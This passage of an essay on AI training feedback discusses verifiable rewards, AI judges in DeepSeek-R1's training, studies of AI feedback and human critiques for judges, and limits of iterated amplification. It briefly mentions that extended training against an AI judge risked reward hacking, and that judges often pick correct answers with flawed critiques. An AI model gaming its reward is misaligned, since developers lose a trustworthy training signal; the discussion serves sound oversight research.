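The pattern of progress fits the explanation based on checkable answers. According to *o1 a technical primer*, a forum post about OpenAI's first reasoning model, the model improved greatly on tasks with something close to a correct answer but not on subjective ones such as creative writing. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025) estimates that much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 came from companies acquiring better reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a way to score the results. Guo and colleagues write that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, rather than large-scale human annotation.

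People are still part of the process, however. Lambert reports that developers still use large amounts of RLHF on reasoning models trained with large amounts of RLVR. Training on checkable tasks can therefore explain why human ratings make up a smaller share of the signal, but not why a developer would leave its remaining raters without AI help.

#### Cheaper AI judges

An AI judge can take over the remaining work, as it did in the training of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model. For each prompt, V3 wrote its own answer and used it to compare two candidate answers four times, with the candidates in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. At the prices Lambert estimates, the 264,000 verdicts behind those pairs would cost less than $2,640, while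 having a person compare each pair once would cost at least $66,000.

The stage that used this reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 percent. That may overstate the improvement, since an AI judge supplied both the reward and the score. DeepSeek used this kind of reward for only 400 steps at the end of training because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, whereas an answer key could support thousands of steps.

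In the experiments on fixed answers, people with AI help rarely did better than the AI alone, which also favors this explanation. The comparison proposed earlier would settle the question by training one model on assisted human ratings and another on the verdicts of an AI judge with the same critic.

Some apparent successes of AI feedback come from using a stronger model to give the feedback than to write the fine-tuning answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe for open models, in which developers fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it further on GPT-4's preferences between answers. The second step often raised the model's success rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4, with no feedback step, worked just as well or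 better. GPT-4's feedback added little when a model had already trained on GPT-4's answers.

Almost all of the improvement had therefore come from using a critic stronger than the model that wrote the training answers. This passes knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, which is not amplification. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so experiments of this kind may exaggerate how well AI feedback would work at the frontier.

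They do not show that it would fail there. In the Google DeepMind experiment with mathematics problems, the policy became better than its judge and kept improving for a while. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model can need more compute to read two long answers than to write a new one.

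#### Human critiques as training data

Human judgment may also have moved earlier, to shaping the AI judge. Constitutions and rubrics guide the judge in general terms, while two papers from 2026 use people's written comments on particular answers to shape it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing between two answers. Developers usually reward such a judge for choosing the answer that people preferred. With only two options, it can often choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure. It called both answers accurate, but a person had noticed historical errors in the worse answer. Even among leading models, 20 to 30 percent of correct choices came with flawed critiques. This may be an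 overestimate, because a sound criticism could count as flawed if the human critic had not made it.

The team at Alibaba therefore gave the judge an extra reward when it chose correctly and its main points matched a person's critique. A second model learned to predict this reward, so it could score critiques of answers that no person had commented on. Judges trained this way were more accurate than those trained only on people's choices.

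In the same study, the researchers asked AI models to tell sound critiques from flawed ones in 49 cases. GPT-5-mini was right 49 percent of the time without help and 86 percent when it could compare the main points with a person's critique. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73 and 92 percent. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that people noticed things the models would otherwise have missed.

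Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make fuller use of the critiques. They took 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference. An AI model turned the critiques into lists of key points, and a rubric generator learned to write similar lists for new pairs. During training, a verifier compared the judge's critique with the list and calculated

score = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

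where m is the number of points the critique makes correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. With three correct points, one omission and one error, the score is 0.67. If the critique had omitted both of the last two points, the score would be 0.75, so saying something false costs more than saying nothing. When all the judge's attempts chose the wrong answer, it could use the list to revise one of them. The resulting judges did better than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, and once trained, they worked without the list.

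These methods bring back part of the human judgment that RLVR removed. In IDA, the model H′ learned from a small number of H's decisions and then made many more for H. The rubric generator similarly learns which questions a person would ask about an answer. Human judgment therefore shapes how the AI judge divides up an evaluation, but not how the policy solves the problem. The method is still limited by what the critics notice, and benchmarks with fixed answers do not show how accurate the judges would remain when a policy trains against them.

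AI help may also be more useful for written critiques than for individual ratings. In EnGRICH, each human critique supports training on five pairs, so a developer could justify using more time and AI assistance on each critique. The experiments suggest that human critiques improve AI judges, but they used fairly small judges and do not show that frontier developers work this way.

#### Undisclosed assistance

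Secrecy could explain why developers disclose so little about what raters see. It is compatible with all the other explanations, since a company could use answer keys for mathematics, AI judges for ordinary chat and assisted experts for its hardest comparisons. But it has the least direct support. Answer keys and AI judges are well documented, so secret assistance isn't needed to explain why raters provide less of the signal.

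### Tasks that neither checks nor AI judges cover well

Many tasks still can't be checked automatically. In 2024, Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article, telling a joke or answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task without a dependable reward, and say that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem. Other tasks can be checked, but too slowly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt slowed down training.

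A person can judge a joke or a summary without help from a tree of assistants, so these are not necessarily tasks for IDA, which was meant for work that people cannot judge alone. An AI judge is also hardest to trust on that work, because nobody has an answer key to test it against. When DeepSeek lacked a reliable reward, it used supervised data made with human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. That is sensible, but it ties the model closely to what people can already write or recognize, which is the limit IDA was supposed to overcome.

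The reply about missing evidence further narrows the case for IDA. If nobody knows how a city's population will change over the next 30 years, dividing up the question of where to build a railway will not supply the answer. The case is stronger when the evidence is available but there is too much for one person to examine. A reviewer checking whether a change across hundreds of files creates a security hole has all the code but not the time to follow every connection. A test suite may miss the hole, and an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. A person who could direct many assistants and check their findings might still learn something that no current source of reward provides.
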